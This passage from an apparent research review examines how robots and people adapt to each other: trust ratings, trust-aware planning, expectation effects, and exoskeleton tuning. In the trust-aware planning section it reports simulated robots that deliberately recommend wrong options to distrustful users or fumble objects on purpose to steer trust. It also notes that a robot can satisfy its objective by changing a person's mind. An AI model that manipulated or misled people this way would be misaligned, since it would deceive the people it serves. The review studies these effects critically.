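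That difference is good evidence that the robot caused the switches. People had no reason to tire of their first choice faster in one group than the other. The researchers also told both groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, so the warning can't explain the gap. In filmed interviews, only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

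As with the table, the experiment recorded only that these people changed their strategy, though the published analysis describes this as a change of preference. Many may still have wanted the first bottle.

### How much trust the robot kept

The study's main claim is that the mutual-adaptation robot improved performance while "retaining a high level of user trust". The performance result is well supported, since teams working with that robot scored higher than the one-way teams (p = 0.001). The evidence on trust is weaker because it depends on finding no significant difference between groups of only 16 and 17 people.

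A result like that can mean that two robots are equally trusted, or that the groups were too small to show a gap. The average of 3.94 has a standard error of 0.18. If ratings in the one-way group were about as spread out, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25, and an ordinary test would miss a true gap of half a point about half the time. The researchers' test would miss it more often because it also corrects for comparing three groups. The table-carrying study used half a point as the margin for its non-inferiority test. The researchers ran no such test here, and the one-way robot did have the higher average.

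"Retaining" also implies a before and an after, but people rated their trust only once, after the third trial. The study can therefore show which robot they trusted more at the end, but not whether anyone's trust fell. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* criticizes end-of-experiment questionnaires in general for giving only a "snapshot view". The average for the mutual-adaptation robot also combines two groups with quite different experiences, people who ended at its bottle and people who held out for their own.

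The comparison with the fixed robot is statistically stronger but also flawed, because the researchers did not give its users the warning that the robot had a mind of its own. These users pushed a joystick one way and saw the arm go the other without knowing this might happen. Some of their lower trust may reflect surprise or a suspicion that the equipment was broken.

### What a high rating can reveal about the goal

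In the bottle experiment, people had little chance to give a robot with the wrong goal a lower rating. The researchers assigned the robot whichever bottle the person had not picked, so the "better" bottle was better only in the robot's reward function. Although its goal was arbitrary, the robot still averaged 3.94 for trust.

People who strongly object to the robot's goal are the most likely to give a low rating if it overrules them. The penalty in this design makes the robot give way to them if they object early enough, while people who mind less go along with the goal. Few people are left with a grievance, whether or not the goal was good.

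In a hypothetical example, 80% of users rate a fixed robot highly when its goal suits them and 40% do when it doesn't, so a high rating doubles the odds that the goal suits the user. For a robot that backs down, the 40% might rise to 70%, because most of those who object get what they wanted. A high rating would then multiply the odds by only 1.14. The sensitivity analysis is consistent with this example. A slightly smaller penalty would have turned the mutual-adaptation robot into the fixed one, which people trusted less, without changing its goal.

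When a robot does not give way, users' ratings of it can provide information about their goals. In the second experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, 23 people used a robot arm to spear bites of food with a fork. One version did everything itself, including choosing the bite. It was the fastest, but participants tended to prefer steering the arm without help, which was slower and took far more effort (the difference in ranking was not significant). One complained that the automatic version "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". If the robot had given way, it would probably have avoided this complaint, but its designers would have learned less about what it had got wrong.

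Sharing control also changes whom people blame. Of the eight people in the feeding experiment who failed to get a bite with the automatic version, five blamed the algorithm. When people shared control with the robot, they did not blame the system for its failures, such as misaligning the fork. If this holds generally, approval of a shared-control robot is less sensitive to its mistakes as well as its goals.

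Nikolaidis and colleagues can fairly reply that they never offered the ratings as evidence that the robot's goal was right. They assumed that it was, and asked whether a robot that knows something its user doesn't can act on it without putting the user off. In their own summary of this work, they write that the fixed robot gets the best score "by definition". They can also say that people who insisted got their way, so when those people approved of the robot, it had not pushed them around.

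Both points are right about the experiment, but neither helps an engineer whose robot has learned its goal from a person, because that engineer cannot assume the goal is better. When someone insists, the robot gets its good rating by abandoning its own goal, so the rating shows that the robot gave way at the right moment. The person's earlier refusal is more informative because it is direct evidence that they wanted something else. An engineer would learn more from counting how often people held out, or went back to their first choice as three did in this experiment, than from the average score.

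The penalty disappears when the person and the robot agree, whichever of them changed position. The robot can therefore avoid it either by giving way or by changing the person's mind. Other objectives that reward influencing what people prefer share this feature.

### Planning for trust directly

The penalty counts steps of disagreement, which is only a rough substitute for trust. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested having the robot estimate trust as a hidden quantity. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a robot to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. At each step the person could let the robot pick up an object or step in and pick it up themselves. The researchers used trust ratings and choices from 222 people to estimate how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure,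 and how it affects the decision to step in.

Chen and colleagues' robot moved the cheap plastic bottles first and left the glass until people trusted it more. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in to save the glass 31% less often with this robot than with one that ignored trust and went for the glass first. Average trust ratings over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. In this model, trust concerns only whether the robot can do the job. The researchers assumed that the person and the robot already agreed on what counts as success, and they told participants the value of each outcome in advance. A high trust rating here cannot show that the robot has the right goal, because participants had no reason to doubt that it did.

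Other actions can also raise trust without changing the goal. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot could collect an object by itself or ask its human supervisor for help. A model fitted to the experimental data suggests that asking for help with difficult objects can increase the supervisor's trust.

Some designers reward trust explicitly. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulates a robot that makes recommendations to people who may do the opposite when they distrust it. A robot that planned only for the task learned to exploit this, deliberately recommending the wrong option to people with low trust. The proposed cure is a bonus each time the robot's action increases trust:

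Rₜ(k) = Rₘ(k) + λ(k) × 1(trust increases),

where Rₘ is the task reward at step k, the last term is 1 if trust went up and 0 otherwise, and the weight λ shrinks as the task goes on. The bonus removes the incentive to mislead people, but it also makes higher trust part of what the robot is trying to achieve, so a high trust rating afterwards is partly a measure of how well the bonus worked.

The weight on trust has to shrink because a robot that pursues trust alone does the task worse. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation in which the robot drops the wine glass nine times in ten. A success with the glass is worth 3 and a breakage −9, so each attempt is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, compared with 0 if the person steps in. The robot that maximized the team's reward tried the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, it fumbled the bottles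 on purpose so that the person would trust it less and take the glass. The robot that maximized trust reached for the glass first, when trust was lowest and people were most likely to stop it before they saw it fail, and then built up trust with the easier objects. Its average reward over 10,000 runs was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximized the team's reward.

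## How people revise what they expect of the robot

The simulated robot fumbled plastic bottles on purpose to correct its partner's expectations, so that the partner would keep it away from the wine glass. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) tried a similar tactic on real people in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They begin by observing that newcomers often misjudge what a robot can do and act on that misjudgment until something corrects it.

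People may use a robot better after they revise their predictions of what it will do. If they only lower their standards for it, they are easier to satisfy but work with it exactly as before. The game-theoretic model covers changes in predictions, while most research on satisfaction with robots has concentrated on changes in standards.

### A shared table of payoffs

In the model, the person and the robot play a game for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the robot chooses an action, the person responds, and they earn a shared payoff that depends on both actions. The payoffs form a table with a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. The robot knows the true table, while the person has their own version, which may be wrong. The person picks the response with the highest payoff in their version, which game theorists call a best response.

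Each time the robot plays a row, the person learns all the true payoffs in that row with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. They never forget a row, and they learn nothing about the other rows from it. In the table-carrying model, α was instead the chance that a person switched to the robot's mode. Here, a person who learns a row uses its payoffs to choose a better response to the robot, rather than copying it.

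Nikolaidis and colleagues analyse three versions of the game. In one, the person learns before responding. In another, the person learns from the result of their response, and the robot can see whether they learned. In the hardest version, the person also learns from the result, but the robot has to use their actions in later rounds to infer whether they learned.

In the middle version, the robot has two actions, A and B. The person already knows how to respond to A, which earns the pair 6 a round. B earns the pair 10 if the person responds correctly, but someone who has not learned row B responds wrongly and the pair earns 0. In this example, α is 0.5.

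If the robot plays A for all T rounds, it earns 6T. If it shows B first, it earns nothing in that round. Half the time the person learns, and the robot earns 10 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Otherwise the robot goes back to A and earns 6 in each. The average over the remaining rounds is 8 a round, so the expected total is 8(T − 1).

| Rounds | A every time | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
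| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 32 |

Showing B loses 6 points immediately and gains an average of 2 points in each later round, so it raises the total only when more than three rounds remain afterwards. With a faster learner (α = 0.9), showing B first is better even over three rounds, since it is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 12 = 19.2 points, compared with 18 otherwise.

The robot gains nothing by waiting to show B. In the five-round game, playing A once and then showing B would earn 6 + 24 = 30, the same as never showing B. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a general result for a person who starts without having learned any row: once the robot has taught them a row, it should play the best row they have learned until the end. If a better row had been worth teaching, the robot should have taught it earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it. This result also makes the best plan quick to compute.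 When the robot cannot see what the person has learned, it must treat each row as unlearned, learned or uncertain, which gives 3ᵐ states for m actions, or 59,049 for ten.

An early rating in this game would probably favour the worse plan. After one of the five rounds, a person working with the robot that has the better plan has seen it earn nothing, while a person working with the other robot has seen it earn 6.

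### Clearing a table with a robot that fails first

The experiment used a table with two water bottles, some blue cups and several bins. The person could put the cups in a blue bin, move the bins or empty the bottles. The robot could move one or both bottles to a red bin, or do nothing. The researchers told participants that the goal was to get as many objects as possible into the bins. Each person did the task three times.

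Participants did not know about two of the robot's limits. It had no information about where a green bin stood, so when it reached for a bottle it could push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one, cups and all, off the table. It also could not lift the farther bottle while the bottle was full. The payoffs, in objects cleared per round, were:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the far bottle |
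|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A newcomer has no reason to move the bin or empty a bottle, so the researchers assumed that everyone would start by only clearing cups. They set α at 0.9. Under these assumptions, a robot that reaches for both bottles in every round can expect 0 objects in the first round and about 7.6 over all three rounds, compared with 6 for doing nothing and 6.8 for picking up the closest bottle each time. So the robot reached for both bottles in the first round, even though its model predicted that the attempt would fail.

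The comparison robot assumed "complete adaptation", meaning that a person who learns anything from a round learns the whole payoff table. It therefore began with the closest bottle, where failure is less serious, and then went for both, assuming people now knew to empty the far one. But people can't learn from seeing a robot knock over a bin that it is too weak to lift a full bottle.

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 60 people on a university campus and gave each of them one of four robots. Each robot combined one of the two models of learning with one of two ways of finding out what the person had learned. Either the robot inferred this from what the person did, or the experimenter asked after each round what the person would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed the answer into the robot's program.

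Teams with the robot that failed first cleared more objects than teams with the comparison robot: 42% more when the robot had to infer what people knew, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them (p < 0.001 for the two settings combined). More detailed results support the researchers' explanation. When the robot had to infer what people knew, 6 of the 10 people with the comparison robot left the far bottle full in the second round, so the robot failed to lift it. Of the 11 people whose robot went for both bottles from the start, 8 emptied the far bottle in the second round and all 11 did in the third.

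Three of those 11 got it right by luck, emptying the bottle in the first round before they had any reason to. They said there had been enough time to do it, as did two people with the comparison robot. People also learned from the experimenter as well as from the failure. The experimenter told them that the robot had failed, reported its error message about motor torque, and explained how torque depends on distance and force. An owner might learn much less from a home robot that simply stopped with its gripper around a bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect α to vary between groups of people and between tasks.

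In simulations with randomly generated payoff tables, the robot that assumed people learn one row at a time did better than the other robot over a wide range of game lengths. Its advantage shrank in long games because people eventually learn the true payoffs with either robot.

The experiment has no ratings of trust or satisfaction. Participants answered open-ended questions in filmed interviews, but the published results use their answers only to explain why some people emptied the bottle early. A deliberate early failure helped the team, but we don't know whether it made people think better or worse of the robot.

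The model also assumes that the robot's table is correct. That is reasonable for a motor's torque limit, which the designers can measure. But a robot that learned its reward from a person could have the wrong table, and under this model it would treat that person's disagreement as ignorance and try to correct it. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their game with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person knows the reward and the robot has to learn it.

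### Expected and actual performance

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how expectations affect ratings. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so high expectations lead to high ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge the difference between what they expected and what they got, so people who expected little give the same performance a higher rating.

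Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, measured this difference directly. Twenty Japanese students played a video game in which they guessed, 100 times, which of three hills hid a coin. A robot beside them suggested a hill each time. Sony's robot dog AIBO did so by barking, and a Lego robot did so by beeping. Both robots were right 60% of the time. The students estimated the robot's ability before and after the game, and rated their overall impression of it out of 63 points.

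Nine people raised their estimate, from 43% to 63% on average, and their impression of the robot rose by about 4.9 points. Ten lowered theirs, from 69% to 51% on average, and their impression fell by about 3.4 points. The results did not differ significantly between the two robots.

The researchers sorted people by how their estimates had changed and did not assign anyone to expect more or less, so this apparent contrast could have another cause. For example, someone who was in a better mood when they filled in the second questionnaire might have rated both the robot's ability and their impression of it higher.

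Experiments that set people's expectations at random avoid this problem. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, led 24 people to expect either a lot or a little of one of two pet robots. Those who expected less were less disappointed and judged the robot more competent. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a chat assistant for planning trips with 260 participants. Hidden people played the assistant without knowing how it had been described to each participant. Participants rated the assistant more usable and were more willing to adopt it when it was described as something with low competence, such as a toddler, than as something with high competence, such as a shrewd executive.

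Expecting warmth had the opposite effect. Participants who expected a warm assistant rated it more favourably and talked to it for longer, as assimilation theory predicts. In another study, Khadpe and colleagues found that potential users were more drawn to systems described as highly competent. Modest descriptions of competence may therefore raise ratings among people who try a product while discouraging others from trying it, which would change who gives the ratings.

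### When the robot fails

People's expectations also affect how they judge a robot's mistakes. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues showed 317 people online a short video of either a snack-delivery robot or HERB, the robot from the table-carrying task, in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010). Participants then read a story in which Chris asks the robot for a Coke and, in most versions, gets a Sprite. In half of the versions with a mistake, the robot had warned Chris that it might be hard to tell Coke from other sodas.

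| Five-point rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61 |
| Chris's satisfaction with the service | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| Chris's willingness to use it again | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The first three differences were significant, but the last two were not. The satisfaction rating was 4.64 when the robot brought the right drink and 2.16 when it brought the wrong one and did nothing to make up for it. The mistake lowered satisfaction by about 2.5 points, and the warning restored about 0.2 of that. It lowered trust by about 0.95 points, and the warning restored nearly 0.3. These comparisons are rough because the figures for the warning also include versions in which the robot apologized or offered something in return. They suggest that a warning improves people's opinion of the robot more than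 their opinion of the result.

Lowered expectations may not be the whole explanation. Participants may also have given the robot credit for recognizing its limits when it correctly predicted its own mistake.

Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, set people's expectations with a video rather than a warning from the robot. In their main study, which had 415 valid responses, people first watched a video of a robot doing well or badly in a restaurant, then watched the same robot make three mistakes in a museum. Half of them saw a version in which the robot apologized and explained each mistake. With Furhat, a stationary robot with a projected face, people who had seen it do badly were more satisfied with its explanations than people who had seen it do well (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5, p = 0.03). With Pepper, a wheeled humanoid that dropped an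 object, the first video made no significant difference to satisfaction with the explanations.

Among people who heard no explanation, the first video had no significant effect on how they rated either robot's perception or expressiveness. In an earlier test, the videos did shift both ratings when people answered straight after watching, so the mistakes in the museum seem to have outweighed people's expectations. Lower expectations may soften people's judgement only when combined with something else, such as a reason for the failure.

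Another experiment found that a robot's behaviour matters more than people's expectations of it. Horstmann and Krämer (2020), in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, had 162 people play a guessing game and exchange personal questions with Nao, a small humanoid that an experimenter secretly controlled. Beforehand, half the participants read that Nao would one day be a helpful assistant, and the others read that it would compete with humans and take over their tasks. Nao then either conversed well or made grammatical errors and misunderstood answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the interaction 4.23 with the skilled robot and 3.61 with the unskilled one. Ratings differed by half as much between the two descriptions, 4.08 against 3.77, and this difference fell just short of significance in the researchers' combined model.

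But the descriptions were about the robot's future role. Everyone had read that Nao had sophisticated conversational skills, so the unskilled version fell short of what its users had been led to expect. Because no group expected poor skills, the experiment cannot show how much of the lower rating came from disappointment and how much from a worse conversation.

Extreme expectations can persist even when the robot improves. *Believing in BERT* (2016) reports an experiment in which 23 people worked with three versions of a robot that differed in efficiency and in how much they communicated. Two participants who had believed that the robot could juggle gave all three versions very low satisfaction scores. Two people can only illustrate the problem, but a researcher who averaged their scores with everyone else's would mistake the effect of a false belief for a fault in the robots.

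Ratings also change over time when no one tries to change expectations. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people remotely operated robots in a simple pick-and-place task and rated them several times. After each interaction, they found the robots less warm and felt less discomfort, and both changes were significant. Their ratings of competence did not change significantly (p = 0.072). A questionnaire that combined the three scales could show little change even when people's views had changed on two of them.

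### Understanding more or expecting less

A person's rating of the table-clearing robot could rise from 2 out of 5 after the first round to 4 after the third for at least two reasons. They may have worked out that the robot can't lift a full bottle, started emptying the bottle, and seen the team clear four objects instead of none. Or they may have given up on the second bottle, settled for two objects a round, and decided that this was decent work for a robot.

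Learning that a robot can't lift a full bottle can lower a person's opinion of its strength and also teach them how to work around the limit. Experiments therefore have to measure opinion and use separately, and most measure only one. In the soda study, participants read about Chris and could not act on the warning, so any rise in their ratings came from a changed opinion of the robot. In the table-clearing experiment, the score showed that people had learned to use the robot better, but nobody rated the robot.

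In the coin game, people whose estimate of the robot had risen scored 145.9 points and those whose estimate had fallen scored 138.8, not a significant difference. This fits the idea that people's opinions of the robot changed but their use of it did not. They could have used it better, since always following the robot would have earned 168 points on average, with one point for each of the first 80 coins and ten for each of the last 20. But luck alone would move one player's score by about 22 points, so a real improvement could easily go undetected in groups of nine and ten people.

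The most useful measurement is how people rate the same performance at two times. Researchers could record a few rounds in which the robot does well, badly or in between, and ask each person to rate the recordings before and after working with it. If someone rates the recordings higher the second time, their standard has dropped, or at least they judge the same behaviour more leniently. If their ratings of the recordings stay the same while their ratings of live rounds rise along with the score, the team is doing better and the person has noticed.

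A rising score does not prove that the person understands the robot, because practice at handling the objects can raise it too. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the robot will do. In the table-clearing experiment, the question after each round came close to this, because people had to know what the robot was about to get wrong to answer it correctly. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) measured how quickly people stepped in to fix a robot's failure and how often they succeeded, separately from their satisfaction with its explanations. Measures like these would show whether someone understands the robot better even when their satisfaction has not changed.

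Researchers need to know what people expected at the start. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) recommends asking them in a questionnaire before the experiment, alongside the usual questions about age and background, and notes that these expectations will probably change over time. It adds that a robot that can do very little can match people's expectations and still be unpleasant to work with. Berzuk, Simon and Young (2025) say that designers still have no systematic way to analyse and describe what people expect of a robot, and propose a framework based on theories of what people expect of each other.

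Even repeated ratings of the same recording need careful interpretation. Someone who has learned why the robot drops things may forgive a recorded failure because they now know how hard the task is, and that is reasonable. Their new rating is better informed, but less likely to reveal a fault that the designers could fix.

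## How practice changes the benefit people get and the settings they choose

A robot that pushes on a person's body takes physical practice to use, so someone who knows exactly what it will do may still be clumsy with it. Powered exoskeletons, which are wearable robots that push on a joint as the wearer moves, show this most clearly. An ankle exoskeleton, for example, helps to press the foot down at the end of each step. A few numbers define how the device pushes, and researchers can calculate how much energy the wearer spends by analysing their breath. They can therefore measure how much a person gains from better settings, and how much the same person gains from practice while the settings stay the same.

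### Tuning a device on its wearer

Most of this research uses human-in-the-loop optimization, which tunes the device by trying settings on the person, measuring the results and using them to choose the next settings. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) recommend this method for robots that work closely with the body, because designers often can't predict how a person will respond.

Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, used an algorithm to tune a pair of ankle exoskeletons. Four numbers described the push in each step: the peak torque (turning force), its timing in the stride, and how long the torque took to rise and to fall. The algorithm started with an initial estimate of the best values and drew seven random variations on it. The wearer walked with each variation for two minutes while a breath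 analyser estimated their energy use. The algorithm then ranked the variations, moved its estimate towards those that required the least energy, and drew seven more. As the estimate became more certain, the algorithm drew variations from a narrower range.

In this procedure, the researchers chose low energy use as the reward in advance, so the algorithm only has to learn which settings let each wearer walk with the least energy, not what the wearer wants. But the wearer is also learning to walk with the device, so a drop in energy use from one round to the next may come from better settings or from the wearer's practice.

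Poggensee and Collins started every round with the same generic setting, the average of the settings that the procedure had found for ten people in a pilot study. Because this setting never changed, any improvement while using it had to come from the wearer. Each 18-minute round had nine two-minute walks, the last with the algorithm's current best guess.

### Separating practice from tuning

The experiment tested 15 healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton. On the first day they walked in ordinary running shoes, in the exoskeleton switched on but applying no torque, and in the exoskeleton with the generic setting. They returned for five training days, each with 72 minutes of walking followed by tests.

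The researchers randomly assigned five people to each of three kinds of training. One group walked only with the generic setting. They heard a sound every two minutes, as the other groups did when their settings changed, and did not know that their own setting stayed the same. In the continued-tuning group, the algorithm picked up each day where it had stopped the day before. In the restarted-tuning group, it started from the same initial guess every day, so people kept experiencing widely different settings.

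| Training | Energy saved with the generic setting, after training | Energy saved with the person's own tuned settings | Time to reach expertise with the generic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic setting only | 28.2% | Not applicable | 218 minutes |
| Continued tuning | 30.6% | 39.3% | 131 minutes |
| Restarted tuning | 17.5% | 11.6% | 81 minutes, but levelled off at a smaller saving |

Energy savings are relative to walking in the exoskeleton while it applied no torque. On the first day, after at most 12 minutes of assistance, the generic setting saved an average of 10.0%. The group that trained only on that setting reached 28.2% with no change to the device.

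For the group with continued tuning, the total saving splits into three parts:

| Part of the saving | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Generic setting on the first day | Average of all 15 participants | 10.0 |
| Practice | 30.6 − 10.0 | 20.6 |
| Customization | 39.3 − 30.6 | 8.7 |
| Total | | 39.3 |

Practice accounts for about half of the total saving and customization for a little under a quarter. The saving rose from 10.0% to 39.3% while an algorithm tuned the device, but about 70% of that rise also appeared with the generic setting, which the algorithm never changed. If Poggensee and Collins had not kept testing the generic setting, they could easily have credited the algorithm with all 29.3 points.

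The split is approximate because the 10.0 is an average over all 15 people, while the other two figures come from only five of them. First-day savings had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the average of any five people could easily be 5 points higher or lower. If these five had started at 15%, practice would account for 40% of their total saving, and if they had started at 5%, it would account for 65%. This is a real concern because some members of the group that trained only on the generic setting already saved a lot of energy on the first day, and that group's improvement over its first-day result was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The continued-tuning group's improvement was significant (p = 0.005).

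The 8.7 points may not all come from fitting the device to the individual. On average, the device pushed harder with the tuned settings than with the generic one (0.68 against 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight), and the push peaked slightly later in the stride. The best time for the peak differed between people by less than 2% of the stride. A stronger generic setting, designed for people with several hours of practice, might have produced part of the gain without individual tuning. Poggensee and Collins acknowledge that factors other than customization may explain some of the gain.

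### How long practice takes

Everyone tried the generic setting at least 32 times during the experiment, which gave the researchers enough data to fit a learning curve:

η = a + a₀e^(−ωt),

where η is the energy cost of walking with the generic setting and t is the minutes of assisted walking so far. A beginner's cost is a + a₀, and with practice it falls towards a. The rate ω determines how quickly it falls.

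Poggensee and Collins counted people as experts once their adaptation curve came within 5% of its plateau. Across all participants this took 109 minutes, longer than most exoskeleton studies last. Earlier estimates had ranged from 18 to 90 minutes.

Suppose a beginner spends 3.0 watts per kilogram and the cost eventually levels off at 2.3. The beginner becomes an expert when the cost falls to 2.415, which is 5% above the final level and leaves 0.115 of the original 0.7 excess. Reaching that point at 109 minutes requires ω to be about 0.0166 per minute. After half an hour of walking, the cost would be about 2.73, so a researcher who stopped then would see only about 40% of the eventual improvement.

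Training with very different settings gave the weakest results. People in the restarted-tuning group levelled off after about 81 minutes at a much smaller energy saving, and by the end some were back at their first-day performance. Poggensee and Collins suggest that these people may have settled on one cautious way of walking that was tolerable with every setting they met, instead of learning to exploit a good setting. The settings the algorithm found for them in a single day saved less energy than the generic setting. Some variation did seem to help. People in the continued-tuning group, who met varied settings early and similar ones later, learned the generic setting faster than people who had practised nothing else. A robot that keeps changing to suit its user may therefore speed up the user's learning or disrupt it, depending on how much it changes and for how long.

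People's movements changed too. The generic setting applied the same torque at the same point of every stride, but the mechanical power an exoskeleton delivers also depends on how the ankle moves. As people became more skilled, they received less power from the device and still spent less energy themselves. Keeping the robot's programming fixed is the simplest way to expose a change in the person, but the physical interaction between them can still change.

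How long people need to practice depends on the device. Panizzolo, Freisinger and colleagues (2019), in *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit assisting the hip joint*, had eight people walk with a 20.4 kg load in five 20-minute sessions. The energy saving rose from 6.2% in the first session to 10.5% in the third and then stayed about the same, so two sessions of practice seemed to be enough. Five of the participants came back five months later and still saved 10.1%, compared with 11.1% at the end of their training. Researchers who reuse participants therefore can't assume that people lose the effects of practice after a few months' break.

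Poggensee and Collins conclude that some earlier studies that seemed to find flaws in exoskeletons may instead have found flaws in how the researchers trained the users. Low ratings could also reflect poor training, because people who rate a device in their first 15 minutes are partly rating their own inexperience.

### Energy saved is not approval

Poggensee and Collins did not collect preference data, but they mention that many participants disliked the assistance at first and had a better opinion of it by the end, and that people who had found the generic push too strong became more comfortable with it. These informal observations are what one would expect if practice alone can raise approval, since the generic setting was the same on the first and last days.

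Energy use can't substitute for the missing ratings. In Panizzolo and colleagues' study, people reported less exertion when the suit was on than when it was off, so they did notice that it helped. But their exertion ratings late in each powered walk did not change significantly as the energy saving grew by about two thirds. The ratings were 11.5 in the first session and 11.3 in the fifth, on a scale from 6 to 20. The people who saved the most energy also did not report the largest drop in exertion.

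People can also prefer settings other than those that minimize energy use. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, had 11 beginners use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton until they liked it, which took about 11 minutes. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than when walking with no assistance. If they had been trying to use as little energy as possible, any change to their settings should have increased energy use. The researchers moved each timing by up to 8% of the stride in either direction and found no significant change. They think that people also considered other things, such as comfort, though the energy differences may have been too small to measure in 11 people.

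Even with the assistance settings they had chosen themselves, people felt less in control of their own movements than they did without assistance. Their average score on a questionnaire about this feeling, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 without assistance to 0.49 with their chosen settings. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that longer practice might narrow the gap, but did not test this.

The conflict between what people prefer and what helps them may be sharper for people who need the help. *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (Choe, Chappell and colleagues, 2026) studied nine stroke survivors using a device that electrically stimulates the calf muscles to help them push off. The patients compared 25 stimulation patterns for safety, comfort and assistance while the researchers recorded how they walked, and 36 clinicians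 judged videos of the same walks. In models fitted to these data, the patterns that scored best on preference tended to score poorly on movement, and vice versa. Nobody has yet walked with the proposed compromise settings, but the result is a reason not to assume that a setting patients approve of helps them walk better, or that they will approve of one that does.

### Letting people choose their own settings

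Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, measured preference directly by having participants adjust ankle exoskeletons while walking on a treadmill. Participants moved a finger across a blank grid on a tablet, where one axis controlled the peak torque and the other its timing. They did not know what they were adjusting, so they had to choose by feel. According to Exoskeleton Report's article *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the researchers also changed the grid's position and orientation for every trial so that participants could not find an earlier choice by remembering its place on the screen.

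Twelve participants were new to exoskeletons and 12 were "knowledgeable". Participants took an average of 105 seconds to settle on a setting, and chose nearly the same one when they repeated the task. The standard deviation of one person's choices was typically 1.7 newton-metres for torque and 1.5% of the stride for timing. Across the group, preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres and from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride. Nobody chose the maximum available torque. The torque range is nearly seven times the typical standard deviation within one person, so people did want different settings.

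These preferences also changed. The beginners chose higher torque as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable group chose more torque than the beginners. If an engineer set the device to a beginner's first choice and left it there, it would soon be too weak for that person. Ingraham and colleagues rightly see no contradiction between this change and the repeatability they found, since someone's choices can be consistent from one trial to the next and still drift over hours.

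Researchers who test whether ratings are repeatable can easily miss such drift. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, first-time users rated about ten settings of an ankle exoskeleton, then rated the same settings again in a second cycle. The analysis assumes that their sense of comfort stays the same, so any difference between the two cycles counts as unreliability. If a beginner gives a strong setting 40 out of 100 the first time and 60 the second, the scale may be noisy, or the person may have got used to the push. The researchers recognized this problem and reported preliminary observations on adaptation alongside the main results.

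### Changed skill or changed taste

The beginners may have moved to higher torque because their preferences changed or because their skill improved. Their choice alone can't show which. To see why, suppose someone values a setting by the effort it saves minus the unsteadiness it causes, each scored from 0 to 10.

| | Gentle push: effort saved, unsteadiness | Value | Strong push: effort saved, unsteadiness | Value |
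|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2, 1 | 1 | 4, 5 | −1 |
| After practice | 3, 1 | 2 | 6, 2 | 4 |

The beginner chooses the gentle push and later switches to the strong one because practice has changed how the strong push affects them. They still care about effort and steadiness in the same proportions. Now suppose instead that practice had no effect on either score, but the person came to care only a quarter as much about unsteadiness. The gentle push would be worth 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 and the strong one 4 − 1.25 = 2.75, so they would make the same switch because their preferences had changed.

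If practice has changed a person's skill but not their taste, a learned reward defined on effort and steadiness is still correct, and the robot only has to find the setting that now best satisfies it. A change in taste makes the reward itself out of date.

In the skill example, the value of the gentle push also rises, from 1 to 2, while it falls further behind the best option. Poggensee and Collins's experiment seems to have produced something similar. People became more comfortable with the generic setting as they practised, but the torque at which they spent the least energy was still rising when the experiment ended. The timing of the push settled within the first two rounds of tuning. The fitted curve predicted that peak torque would take 106 rounds, or about 32 hours of walking, to settle, and would level off at 1.02 newton-metres per kilogram, nearly twice the generic value. That is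 a long way to extrapolate from 20 rounds, but the upward trend is clear. People would probably have rated the generic setting higher over the same days in which it became a worse fit for them.

The algorithm arrived at stronger settings as people practised, even though it had no information about their preferences. This is the best evidence that skill explains much of the beginners' move to higher torque. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* likewise notes that experienced users can comfortably walk with larger torques than beginners can.

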